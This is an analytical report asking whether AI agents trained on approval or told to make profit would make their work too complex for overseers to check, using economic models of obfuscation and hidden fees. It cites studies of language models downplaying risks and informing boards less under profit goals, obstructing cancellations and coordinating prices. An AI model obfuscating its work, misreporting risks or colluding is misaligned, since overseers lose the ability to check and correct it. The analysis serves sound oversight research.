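# Would AI agents optimised for profit or approval make their work too complex for people to check?

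## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. When an agent submits a 3,000-line software change, an engineer has to decide whether the code goes into the product. A bank customer faces a similar decision when offered a savings account with twelve conditions, and has to judge what the account will really pay once the rules on minimum balances, withdrawals and bonus periods take effect. The agent and the bank both need a person with limited time to accept something that is hard to check, and that person may accept bad code or a bad account because finding the fault would take too long.

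Economists have studied for decades how a firm like the bank can gain when customers struggle to compare its prices or judge what a product is worth. Developers now build AI systems with comparable objectives. Some learn from people's approval of their outputs, and others are told to run small businesses at a profit. If the bank can gain from being hard to understand, such a system might benefit too, and the people who review its work would then become worse at catching mistakes and misconduct.

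### Designers, overseers and sources of difficulty

The term "designer" comes from *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023), which models a seller that chooses separately how good a product is and how hard it is to evaluate. In this report, a designer is whoever makes a product, contract, program or argument and needs someone else to accept it, so the bank and the coding agent are both designers. The overseer is the person or body that must accept or reject the work and has limited time or skill to check it.

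Intrinsic complexity is difficulty that the task requires. A bond that makes a single payment on a fixed date is easier to understand than a security backed by thousands of loans, however honestly the seller describes the two. Replacing a large program's database may take 3,000 lines of code, whoever writes them. Strategic complexity is difficulty that the designer adds, or leaves in, because it changes what the overseer accepts or pays. Asriyan and colleagues give the example of a financial product with unnecessary contingencies and complicated jargon. Because simplifying takes work, a designer can also use complexity strategically without adding any. A bank does this if it could easily cut twelve conditions to four but keeps all twelve because customers then overestimate the return.

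Some difficulty fits neither description. For example, code can be long because the AI that wrote it is poor at writing short code. An overseer usually sees only the total difficulty and cannot tell where it came from. Likewise, in the model of Asriyan and colleagues, the consumer observes how complex the product is, but not how much of that complexity the designer added.

Obfuscation is a broader term than complexity. In this report it means any act that makes prices, terms or quality harder to find or understand, which includes hiding and obstruction. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) applies the term to practices that frustrate consumers' search or make that search less damaging to firms. In the models in *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012), it is an action the buyer can't see that lengthens the time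 needed to learn a price. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car-rental market in which language models acting as sellers could move a fee from the listing to an appendix, or require customers to cancel an extra by phone. Both moves make things harder for the customer without making the rental contract more complex.

### Training and instruction

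A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the many numbers that determine which text it produces for a given input. In the kind of training that matters here, the model produces outputs, a procedure gives each one a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers repeat these steps many times.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes the score from people's judgments. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Since nobody can rate every answer the model will produce in training, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the standard version it assigns each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

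P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high r, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, warns that published results in the field are often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings.

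The reward model learns only from what the raters noticed. If raters overlook errors in long, confident answers, training rewards length and confidence whether or not the answers are correct. If raters mark down answers they cannot follow, training favours plain ones. Whether training for approval makes a model's work more complex therefore depends on how raters react to difficulty.

A developer can also give a model a goal through written instructions, without changing the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the safety evaluation company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop. Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else) contained the sentence "Your task is to generate profits".

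Training and instruction are different kinds of optimisation. Training searches over versions of the model and keeps whatever scored well, including habits that nobody asked for or noticed, and those habits remain when the task changes. An instruction leaves the model unchanged and relies on it to infer what the goal requires, so the goal disappears when the instruction is removed. An experiment on a model instructed to make money is therefore weak evidence about a model trained with money as its reward, and vice versa.

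Instructions alone can still change behaviour a good deal. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) cast eight language models as assistants at a fictional manufacturer. Each reviewed documents that paired an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, with a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In some trials, an extra paragraph in the prompt made profitability the primary objective, without asking the models to play down risks. With that paragraph, the share of judgments that accepted the reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points, and recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent, so the people in charge would have heard about fewer problems. It is less clear that the profit objective itself caused the change. In a follow-up with four of the models, a bare profit objective shifted judgments by 8.3 points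 and a request for sound business judgment shifted them by 7.2, while an objective concerned only with safety had almost no effect. The paper treats sound judgment as one of several objectives that serve profit, but a more cautious reading is that most ordinary business framings have this effect.

The two kinds of optimisation also interact, because every model has already been trained by the time it receives an instruction. The same profit paragraph moved OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini by more than 15 points but did not move Claude Haiku 4.5. In the car-rental simulation, when Huang and Xiao replaced only the model that played the sellers, a market with avoidable extra fees became one where sellers charged none in 87 percent of their pricing periods. A finding about AI agents told to make a profit may therefore hold for one developer's models but not for another's.

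### What "deliberately" could mean

The "because" in the definition of strategic complexity can refer to three different ways the complexity came about. People who ask whether an AI system would deliberately make its work hard to check may mean any of the three, and each needs different evidence.

Training may have selected for hard-to-follow answers without anyone intending it. If such answers get past raters slightly more often, the algorithm makes them more likely, and the finished model writes that way out of habit. Comparing versions of a model could provide evidence for this. Answers should become harder to follow during training than the tasks require, and this effect should be larger when the raters are worse at checking. A fixed habit should also persist where no one is going to review the work.

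A system may also work out, in a particular situation, that making its work hard to check would help it, and do so for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behavioural test for this kind of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

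The same test can be applied to the 3,000-line change by telling the agent that the change will be accepted whatever it looks like, then seeing whether it writes something shorter and clearer. If it does, that is some evidence that the code was hard to check in order to secure approval. If the code stays the same, habit or the demands of the task are better explanations. A related test is to vary the overseer. Huang and Xiao found that about half of the simulated sellers obstructed cancellation when the customers were simple programs that did not read the terms, while hardly any did so when the customers were language models that usually read them. The sellers seem to have been responding to how closely customers looked, although the two groups of customers also differed in other ways.

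Conditional behaviour does not prove intention, however. Training can produce a conditional habit, such as writing at length whenever the prompt mentions a busy reviewer, without the model reasoning about the effect. The intervention can also change more than it is supposed to. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but naming the explosive may have alerted the model to what it was translating. Telling a coding agent that approval is certain could likewise suggest that quality does not matter, or that someone is running a test.

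For this reason researchers also read the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined emails between language models that ran competing vending businesses, and used a separate model to check the reasoning before each email for explicit intent. One agent's reasoning listed contacting a rival about price coordination as a priority, and the agent then proposed common prices to that rival. This is fairly direct evidence that the agent planned to fix prices, but not that it planned to make anything complex. Reasoning text also may not accurately reflect what produced the behaviour.

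Finally, a person may have told the system to obfuscate. A manager could write a prompt asking for terms that customers will not understand, or a developer could knowingly reward such terms. An order to make a profit does not count, even if it leads to obfuscation. Prompts, reward specifications and company correspondence can help to confirm this explanation or rule it out. Li and colleagues report that their agents had orders to run the business profitably and no guidance on conduct in either direction, and a search of the 52 machine-readable archived requests found no instruction to deceive or collude.

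### Why rational buyers might make the problem disappear

A classic argument gives a reason to expect little trouble from any of this. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. He can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law would expose him. The buyer knows this, so when he withholds something, she asks herself why.

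Suppose that a product is worth 100, 60 or 20 to the buyer, that the three qualities are equally common, and that she pays what she expects the product to be worth. If every seller stays silent, she pays the average, 60. The seller of the best product can prove its quality and collect 100, so he does. The buyer then infers that a silent seller's product is worth 60 or 20, and she pays only 40 for it. The seller of the middling product now does better by proving that it is worth 60. Only the seller of the worst product stays silent, so the buyer can tell that his product is worth 20. Economists call this unravelling.

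In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always show the buyer the full data, so he never chooses a report that leaves her with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so her estimate from the report and her estimate from the full data have the same mean. Since the first is never below the second, the two must be equal, and the salesman has in effect disclosed everything that bears on her decision. The buyer sustains this outcome by assuming the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

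The argument about silence also applies to complexity. If a customer treats an account she cannot understand as a bad one, a bank with a good account has a strong reason to describe it plainly. Asriyan and colleagues prove a version of this for their model, in which the designer earns more from getting a bad product accepted than a good one. If simplifying a product lets the consumer see its quality perfectly, the designer makes only good products and always simplifies them, and the consumer always accepts. A bad product would have to be complex to escape detection, but the consumer would infer from the complexity that it was bad. By this reasoning, an engineer who rejected every change she could not follow would soon receive only sound, readable ones.

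*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, observes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, with sellers disclosing selectively, burying unfavourable information or adding complexity to obscure important features. This happens because the argument for unravelling relies on assumptions that do not always hold.

Complexity is a sign of low quality only if disclosure takes little effort. Milgrom's salesman communicates without effort or expense, but rewriting a contract in plain language or splitting a large change into reviewable pieces takes work. If the overseer's extra confidence isn't worth that work, good designers will also leave things complex.

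The argument also requires the overseer to understand perfectly what the designer discloses. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, up to her limit, and she assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst she has seen. A bank customer willing to read only three of the twelve conditions would see the best three. She is not fooled on average, but she cannot tell whether a particular bank's other nine conditions are harmless or ruinous. The argument is weaker still if reviewers sometimes make mistakes even on simple products, because a good designer may then prefer not to have the product examined closely.

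The buyer must also be able to detect that something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice, a seller may have nothing more to report, and the buyer can't easily tell such a seller from one who is withholding information. Intrinsic complexity can likewise make needless complexity hard to detect. If some honest jobs need 3,000 lines, an engineer who rejects every long change will reject good work too.

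Above all, the buyer has to draw the inference. Buyers who never think about a missing charge put no pressure on the seller to reveal it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this step in a laboratory game between informed senders and uninformed receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Receivers were not sceptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback, and a customer who opens a savings account every few years hardly gets any. An engineer who reviews an agent's code every day gets more, provided that faults surface and someone traces them to the change that caused them.

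## Hidden charges and buyers who do not look

Competition may not protect buyers who never ask what a seller is keeping from them. If one bank hides a fee, a rival could try to win its customers by telling them about the fee and offering a fairer account. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed why the rival may have no reason to do so.

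"Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets" tries to explain why firms hide information that would cost almost nothing to show. Ink cartridges cost about ten times as much as the printer over its life, but in a survey the paper cites, only 3 percent of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought. On Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about that printer. A shrouded attribute is a charge or feature that some buyers do not take into account when they choose. Naive buyers do not foresee it, while sophisticated buyers do and can avoid it with some effort or expense.

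### The hotel with the cheap room

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate their model with a hotel that sells rooms and also charges for extras such as parking and telephone calls. Each hotel first sets a price for the room and a price for the extras, and decides whether to hide the price of the extras or advertise it for free. Guests then choose a hotel, and those who expect the extras to be expensive can arrange to do without them, for example by taking a taxi instead of renting a car they would have to park. On arrival, all guests see the price of the extras, and those who made no other arrangements pay it.

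Naive guests think about the extras only if someone points them out. Sophisticated guests always think about them, and when a hotel hides the price, they assume it is the highest the hotel can get away with. That price has a limit, because a guest who gets an outrageous bill may complain or walk out.

Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to supply, extras cost nothing to supply, and the hotel can charge at most 30 for them. A sophisticated guest can avoid the extras at a cost of 10 in money and inconvenience. Sixty percent of guests are naive.

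A hotel that hides the charge collects 30 from 60 percent of its guests, or 18 per guest on average. If hotels compete until none makes a profit, the price of a room falls to 100 − 18 = 82. A naive guest sees a price of 82 but pays 112 once the hidden charge is added. A sophisticated guest pays 82 and spends 10 on avoiding the extras, for a total of 92.

Now a rival opens that charges 100 for a room, includes the extras, and advertises what the other hotels are doing.

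| Guest | Total cost at a hotel that hides the charge | Total cost at the transparent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 112 (expects 82) | 100 |
| Naive, after seeing the rival's advertisement | 92 | 100 |
| Sophisticated | 92 | 100 |

The advertisement saves the naive guest 20, but she saves it by staying at the first hotel and avoiding the extras. The rival gains no customers, because it would have to charge less than 92 to attract her, which is below its costs. The first hotel has no reason to educate her either, because it would lose the 30 she would have paid for the extras. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing": education makes a customer less profitable, and no firm can collect any of what she gains.

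The condition for hiding to persist follows from the same comparison. Let c be the cost of the room, α the share of naive guests, p the price of the extras and e the cost of avoiding them. Competition sets the room price at c − αp, so a sophisticated guest bears c − αp + e at a hotel that hides the charge and c at the transparent one. She prefers the first if

αp > e,

that is, if the naive share times the add-on price exceeds the cost of avoidance. Here 18 exceeds 10. Hiding survives whenever more than a third of guests are naive. If only 30 percent were, a room would cost 91, a sophisticated guest would bear 101, and the transparent hotel could win her at 100. Hotels would then advertise the price of their extras and lower it to 10, at which point nobody gains by avoiding them, and rooms would cost 90.

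Sophisticated guests are as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer, but they respond by avoiding the extras rather than the hotel, so the hotel loses no guests by hiding the price. It loses 18 on each sophisticated guest, but it can't easily get rid of them because a higher room price would drive away the naive guests too.

Guests bear an average of 104, counting both money and effort, for a stay that costs 100 to provide. The difference of 4 is the effort that 40 percent of them put into avoiding extras that cost nothing to supply. The transfer from naive guests to sophisticated ones is much larger. Naive guests pay 12 more than their stay costs to provide, while sophisticated guests bear 8 less, even with their effort included.

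Experience can undo this arrangement. Suppose that every guest faces the charge twice, and that a naive guest pays it the first time and avoids it the second. A room still costs 82, but a sophisticated guest now spends 10 twice to avoid the charge, for a total of 102, so she chooses the transparent hotel. The share of naive guests needed to sustain hiding doubles to two thirds. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they hold an account. They still expect hiding to last in many markets, because new naive customers keep arriving, people forget small charges, and firms invent new ones.

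The condition also applies to each feature of a product separately. A hotel might advertise the price of breakfast, which most guests think about, and hide the price of a phone call. Gabaix and Laibson's model therefore predicts that sellers will mainly hide charges that are high, easy to avoid and overlooked by many buyers. Easy avoidance helps the hotel keep hiding the charge because informed guests can avoid it without leaving.

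### Products that would not sell at their full price

Hiding a charge does not raise the hotels' profits in this model, because competition turns the revenue into cheaper rooms. Some real firms seem to keep part of it. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) cites Ellison and Ellison's study of the obfuscation strategies used by online retailers of computer parts as evidence that such strategies can produce surprisingly large profits on nearly identical products. It also cites a large German bank that took in €2,560 per customer per year from securities transactions, or 2.4 percent of the average portfolio, which was probably far more than it cost to serve a customer.

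Their explanation is that visible prices sometimes cannot fall far enough to give the money back. US law prevents a mutual fund from offering discounts to new investors at the expense of existing ones, so the fee for joining cannot go below zero. A credit card company could pay people to take its card, but it would attract many who took the money and never used the card.

In the basic version of their model, all buyers are naive and nobody can avoid the hidden charge. Any firm can reveal every firm's charges to every buyer at no cost. Suppose a product costs 100 to supply, its visible price cannot go below 90, and firms can add a hidden charge of 30. Every firm then charges 90 plus 30 and makes 20 on each customer. A firm that reveals the charges can undercut the others and take the whole market, but informed buyers will pay no more than the product is worth to them.

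If the product is worth 105, a firm that reveals the hidden charge can make at most 5 per buyer in the market. With ten firms of equal size, each was making 20 on a tenth of the buyers, or 2 per buyer in the market, so revealing the charge is more profitable and firms stop hiding it. With three firms, each was making 6.7 per buyer in the market, so hiding the charge is more profitable. More competition therefore helps buyers, as long as the product is worth what it costs to make.

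If the product is worth only 95, informed buyers will pay less than it costs to supply. No firm can profit by revealing the charge, however many firms there are. In symbols, hiding persists if

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − c

for every firm, where s is the firm's market share, f the lowest possible visible price, a the hidden charge, c the cost of supply and v what the product is worth to buyers over and above their best alternative. When v is less than c the right-hand side is negative and the condition always holds. So bad products can be more reliably profitable than good ones, because they could not survive an honest description.

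A product can also be wasteful simply because a better alternative exists. Heidhues and colleagues argue that actively managed mutual funds are wasteful in this way, because they are inferior to cheap funds that track the market. Sophisticated investors buy the cheap funds and put no pressure on the managed funds to explain their fees. If a firm educated naive investors, they would also move to the cheap funds, where competition leaves hardly any profit, so most firms have little reason to educate them. A seller with a large enough cost advantage in the better product would still gain by doing so, and the model allows for limited efforts by specialists such as Vanguard. This account fits several known facts about mutual funds and credit cards, but it was fitted to those facts afterwards, and other explanations may fit them too.

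If buyers overlook both a charge and a benefit worth at least as much, telling them about the two together does not put them off, and a firm gains by doing so. Such charges therefore do not stay hidden, even here. The problem is limited to surprises that buyers would not have wanted.

### Buyers who cannot tell which offer is best

The buyers in *Shrouded Attributes* and *Inferior Products* overlook part of the price. Other buyers know that prices differ but cannot work out which is lowest. Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, modelled firms that sell the same product and choose both a price and how complicated to make that price. In the model, complexity keeps some buyers from becoming informed, which gives every firm more power over its price.

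Chioveanu's *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (2018) describes a market in which informed buyers take the cheapest offer and confused buyers pick a firm at random. Suppose there are ten firms, and each firm that complicates its price confuses another 10 percent of buyers. If four firms do so, 40 percent of buyers are confused. Each firm gets a tenth of them, or 4 percent of the market, whatever it charges. The other 60 percent go to the cheapest firm.

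A firm therefore wants more confusion when its price is high and less when its price is low. No single price can be stable. If every firm charged the same amount, one could cut its price slightly and win all the informed buyers. If such cuts drove prices down to cost, a firm would earn more by charging the maximum and selling only to its share of the confused buyers. In equilibrium, firms vary their prices unpredictably, pairing high prices with the greatest complexity and low prices with the least. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, a laboratory study, found this pairing when computers played the buyers, and weaker evidence of it when people did.

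Carlin finds that firms tend to add more complexity as competition increases. One explanation is that a firm is less likely to be the cheapest of ten than the cheapest of two, so competing for informed buyers becomes less worthwhile than relying on confused ones. The effect is not general, and competition can reduce complexity when a buyer examines each product before accepting it, as the next section explains.

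However, the amount of complexity in a market is a poor guide to how badly its buyers are doing. Chioveanu modelled different ways that buyers' confusion could build up as more firms complicate their prices. In a market with very many firms, nearly all of them choose high complexity in every version of the model. Industry profits approach their highest possible level if the first few complicated prices cause most of the confusion, but approach zero if confusion spreads only once most prices are complicated. In the two-firm version, making buyers more sophisticated lowers prices but does not change complexity.

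Firms sometimes want less confusion than they could create. In *Firm prominence and price framing*, Chioveanu, Gu and Wenzel (2026) consider two firms, one better known and therefore more likely to attract a confused buyer. Each can present its price in a simple or complex format, and buyers become confused if the formats differ or if both are complex. The lesser-known firm sometimes keeps its price simple because it needs enough buyers who can compare prices.

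A measure that reduces one source of confusion can lead firms to use a worse one. Suppose the well-known firm attracts 80 percent of confused buyers, different formats confuse 60 percent of all buyers, and two complex formats confuse 90 percent. The paper's formulas imply that the lesser-known firm keeps its format simple, so 60 percent of buyers are confused. If a public body then made different formats easier to compare, so that they confused only 40 percent, the lesser-known firm would switch to the complex format and 90 percent of buyers would be confused.

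### When confusion counts against the seller

In all of this work, a confused buyer is as likely to buy from a firm she can't understand as from one she can. But Edwards (2018), in *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers*, cites experiments and surveys in which people prefer simple options and associate complex promotions with high prices. He built a two-firm model in which some confused buyers choose the simpler offer and the rest choose at random.

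In his main numerical example, 75 percent of buyers are informed if both firms keep things simple, 50 percent if one obfuscates and 25 percent if both do. When confused buyers all choose at random, each firm keeps things simple half the time. If a quarter of the confused buyers favour simplicity, that rises to 75 percent of the time. If half of them do, both firms always keep things simple, without any regulation and without all buyers becoming experts. At that threshold, a firm that obfuscates alone confuses an extra 25 percent of buyers, which softens price competition, but it loses the half of the confused 50 percent who avoid complexity, so the gain and loss are equal.

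The result changes if firms choose how complex to be before they set prices, as they might with the design of a website. Edwards also considered this case. With the same figures for informed buyers, both firms obfuscate as long as no more than half of the confused buyers prefer simplicity. Even if all of them do, each firm still obfuscates half the time. When only one firm is simple, it charges more on average than its complex rival, because some buyers will not consider the complex offer.

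Better-informed buyers can also lead firms to make their offers more confusing. If everyone understood two simple offers perfectly, competition would eliminate both firms' profits, and either firm could gain by making its own offer harder to understand. Firms keep their offers simple only if some buyers are confused even by simple offers, which leaves the firms a profit to protect.

*Obfuscation and rational inattention* (Janssen and Kasinger, 2024) gives buyers a more active role. Two firms each choose whether to make their price transparent or obscure, then set the price. Buyers decide how much effort to put into learning an obscure price, weighing that effort against the chance of a better deal.

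If obfuscating costs the firms something, there is always an equilibrium in which both are transparent and competition drives prices down to cost. The only other possible outcome is that both obfuscate and charge high prices, which is an equilibrium only if information is expensive enough. Otherwise, one firm can gain by becoming transparent and setting a price just low enough that buyers do not bother to investigate the other, which wins it the whole market. When information is cheap, the profit from joint obfuscation is too small to prevent this. The firms then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would earn more if both obfuscated, but each does better by being transparent.

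Adding firms strengthens the temptation if buyers expect much the same from all of them. If an extra unit of information costs λ, each of N obfuscating firms earns λ/(N − 1), minus what it spends on obfuscating. If λ is 12, each firm earns 12 before that spending when there are two firms and 3 when there are five, and with enough firms obfuscation cannot last.

This is close to the opposite of Carlin's conclusion, because the two models differ in what a buyer can still see when other sellers are obscure. In Carlin's model a confused buyer understands no prices, so she cannot pick out a clear offer among the complicated ones. Janssen and Kasinger's buyer always recognises a transparent price, so a firm that prices transparently is rewarded even though she has no idea what the others charge. However, they assume that buyers infer nothing about a firm's prices from its obscurity.

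The Swedish mobile-phone market motivated the model. Subscriptions there moved from complicated variable charges towards flat monthly fees. Fixed fees made up 54 percent of revenue in 2011 and 83 percent in 2017, and producer prices for telecommunications fell by about 13 percent between 2014 and 2020. Easier access to information, as customers moved online, could have tipped the market from obfuscation to transparency. But these figures do not test the model. They do not measure how hard it was for customers to find out about prices, and a new operator had entered the market with a 3G licence, which might have lowered prices anyway.

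### From buyers to overseers

A model of hidden charges applies to an AI system only if the system's work places a burden on the overseer that she doesn't consider when deciding whether to accept it, and that makes the work easier to produce or more attractive on the surface. For example, a coding agent's change might pass every test but be hard to maintain. The passing tests correspond to the cheap room, and the later repairs to the extras. If the change is long and ugly but causes nobody trouble later, it has no hidden charge.

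The system must also keep what it gains. A hotel keeps its 30 once the guest has paid. An agent that learns from approval during review likewise keeps its reward, even if a fault turns up six months later. A developer can remove some of the gain by delaying part of the reward until faults have had time to surface, but only for faults that someone traces to their source.

The overseer's habits must also have some way of influencing the system's behaviour. Firms can learn from sales what customers overlook. Training on approval provides a similar way for a system to learn from its overseer, whereas an agent that is only told to make a profit would have to work out for itself what its overseer fails to check.

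It also matters whose feedback trains the agent. One careful guest does not change a hotel's pricing when 60 percent of the others are naive, and one careful customer likewise has little influence on a single model trained on feedback from many customers. She may not even complain if the model does the visible part of the job very well and she can catch its hidden faults with little effort. By contrast, a company that trains an agent only on its own engineers' reviews gains nothing from other customers' carelessness, and it bears the consequences of whatever its engineers miss.

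The curse of debiasing is the part of Gabaix and Laibson's model that applies least well to AI agents. The transparent hotel could profit from its warning only if the guest then booked with it. A company that uses a coding agent can pay for an auditor or a second AI system to look for faults, and the checker need not supply any code itself. That removes the model's reason for sellers to stay silent, as long as the checker can find the faults and earns more when it does.

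The models of confusion depend on what people do when they cannot follow something. Suppose that RLHF raters compare a good answer with a worse one, that those who understand both choose the good one, and that confused raters choose at random. If both answers are plain and 20 percent of raters are confused, the worse answer wins 10 percent of comparisons. If the worse answer is complicated and 60 percent are confused, it wins 30 percent. In the standard reward model, its deficit shrinks from about 2.2 points to 0.85. Complexity helps only the worse answer here, because confusing more raters would make the better answer win less often.

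If some confused raters behave like Edwards's buyers and pick the plainer answer, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears once two thirds of them do. Developers can measure how confused raters choose. An engineer reviewing a single change can also send it back, an option the confused buyers in Carlin's and Edwards's models don't have. Confusion then helps the agent only if she approves a change she can't follow.

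## A designer who needs a careful reviewer's approval

Whether an overseer approves work she can't follow depends partly on how good she expected it to be. An engineer may let through a confusing change from a colleague she trusts but send back the same change from a stranger. Asriyan and colleagues built a model around this difference. Their overseer's only weakness is that she sometimes misjudges a product when she examines it. She never forgets a hidden charge or chooses at random, and she knows what designers stand to gain by fooling her.

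### The model

One designer makes one product for one overseer. The designer secretly chooses whether the product is good or bad, and whether to make it simpler or more complex. The designer earns nothing if the overseer rejects the product. If she accepts it, the designer earns more from a bad product than from a good one, perhaps because bad products are cheaper to make.

The overseer sees how complex the product is, then examines it and gets a signal that reads either "good" or "bad". In the model, complexity is the noise in this signal, χ, which is the probability that the signal is wrong. It ranges from 0, where the signal is always right, to 1/2, where it is no better than a coin toss. The designer can't set χ exactly because part of it comes from the task, but complexifying makes high noise more likely.

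She starts with a prior, which is the probability she gives to the product being good before she looks at it. She updates this using the signal and accepts the product if the result is at least

ω = (w₀ − w(B)) / (w(G) − w(B)),

where w(G) and w(B) are what a good and a bad product are worth to her and w₀ is what she gets by refusing. If a good product is worth 1, a bad one −1 and refusing 0, the threshold ω is 0.5.

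### Why trust rewards complexity

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the overseer's prior is 0.9. For now, leave aside anything that she might infer from the complexity itself. If the noise is 0.05, a "bad" signal lowers the probability that the product is good to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32,

so she rejects it. A bad product gets through only when the signal is wrong, which happens 5 percent of the time. If the noise is 0.4, a "bad" signal lowers the probability only to 0.86. She accepts the product whatever the signal, so a bad product always gets through.

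The reviewer is still being careful when she accepts everything, because at a noise of 0.4 this gives the right decision 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for following the signal. With this prior, following the signal is worse than accepting everything whenever the noise is above 0.1.

If her prior is instead 0.2, a "good" signal at a noise of 0.05 raises the probability that the product is good to 0.83. She accepts, so a bad product again gets through 5 percent of the time. At a noise of 0.4, a "good" signal raises the probability only to 0.27, so she rejects everything and no bad product gets through.

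Complexity affects good products in the same direction. When noise rises from 0.05 to 0.4, their chance of acceptance rises from 95 to 100 percent if the reviewer is trusting, and falls from 95 percent to zero if she is suspicious. *Strategic Complexity* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2018), an early version of the paper, explains why. Information can only hurt a product's chances if she would accept it knowing nothing about it, and can only help if she would otherwise reject it.

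Even when the overseer is suspicious, the designer of a bad product gains from making it somewhat harder to judge, as long as the overseer still follows her signal. With a prior of 0.2, the overseer does so until the noise reaches 0.2. A bad product with a noise of 0.15 gets through 15 percent of the time, three times as often as one with a noise of 0.05.

### What the overseer can infer from complexity

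A careful overseer would also ask why a product is complex. If designers make bad products complex more often than good ones, complexity is a warning sign. Asriyan and colleagues take this into account and find that the designer behaves differently in each of five ranges of the prior.

The paper's example uses a threshold of 0.5. Noise follows a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The curve is centred on 0.2 if the designer simplifies and on 0.3 if it complexifies. The paper's formulas then give the following ranges.

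| Overseer's prior | Designer of a good product | Designer of a bad product |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 | Simplifies | Simplifies |
| 0.37 to 0.44 | Simplifies | Sometimes complexifies |
| 0.44 to 0.63 | Simplifies | Complexifies |
| 0.63 to 0.70 | May do either | Complexifies |
| Above 0.70 | Complexifies | Complexifies |

Complexity is a sign of poor quality only in the middle of the table. There, only designers of good products want the overseer to see what they have made. When the overseer's prior that the product is good is very low, even a bad product has to be simple, because it can succeed only if she examines it and mistakes it for a good one. Asriyan and colleagues compare this to a politician with a bad tax reform and no support, who needs voters to read the proposal and misunderstand it.

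When the overseer already thinks a product is probably good, designers of good products make them complex too. She rejects a good product only if she gets a false "bad" signal that is clear enough for her to act on. Simplifying makes false signals rarer, but it also makes her more likely to rely on the signal. If she starts out 80 percent sure the product is good, she rejects 4.8 percent of good products when the designer simplifies them and 3.6 percent when it makes them complex. Complexity helps the designer of a bad product more, because it lowers the chance of rejection from 39 to 28 percent. A politician with a good reform and enough support is in a similar position to the designer of a good product, since a clearer proposal gives voters more opportunity to misread it.

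The prior also has to match what designers make. If every product were good, the overseer would accept everything, and designers would switch to bad products because those pay more. If every product were bad, she would reject everything, and designers would have no reason to improve. This second situation can persist, which is a problem for an overseer who tries to be safe by refusing all work. Otherwise, the share of good products settles where good and bad ones are equally profitable.

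In the paper's example, a designer earns 0.3 from an accepted good product and 1 from an accepted bad one. Under the paper's formulas, 56 percent of products are then good. The overseer accepts about 74 percent of the good ones and 22 percent of the bad ones, so either kind earns the designer about 0.22 on average. The designer simplifies every good product and makes every bad one more complex. The overseer still can't sort them by complexity alone, because some good products are hard to judge however much the designer simplifies them.

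### When a simple product is perfectly clear

If simplifying a product guarantees that the overseer sees its true quality, designers instead make only good, simple products, much as in Milgrom's argument about silence.

In Asriyan and colleagues' proof, the designer of a good product can always get it accepted by making it simple. She would make it complex only if the reviewer also accepted every complex product, whatever signal the reviewer received. But then a designer could make a bad product complex and be just as sure of acceptance. Since designers gain more from bad products, they would all do this, and the reviewer would be wrong to accept complex products. So designers never make good products complex, and the reviewer rejects bad products whether they are complex or simple.

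A careful overseer may still misread work that a rule has made shorter. A machine-checked proof comes closer to guaranteeing a correct reading, at least for the property it proves.

### Demand, alignment and competition

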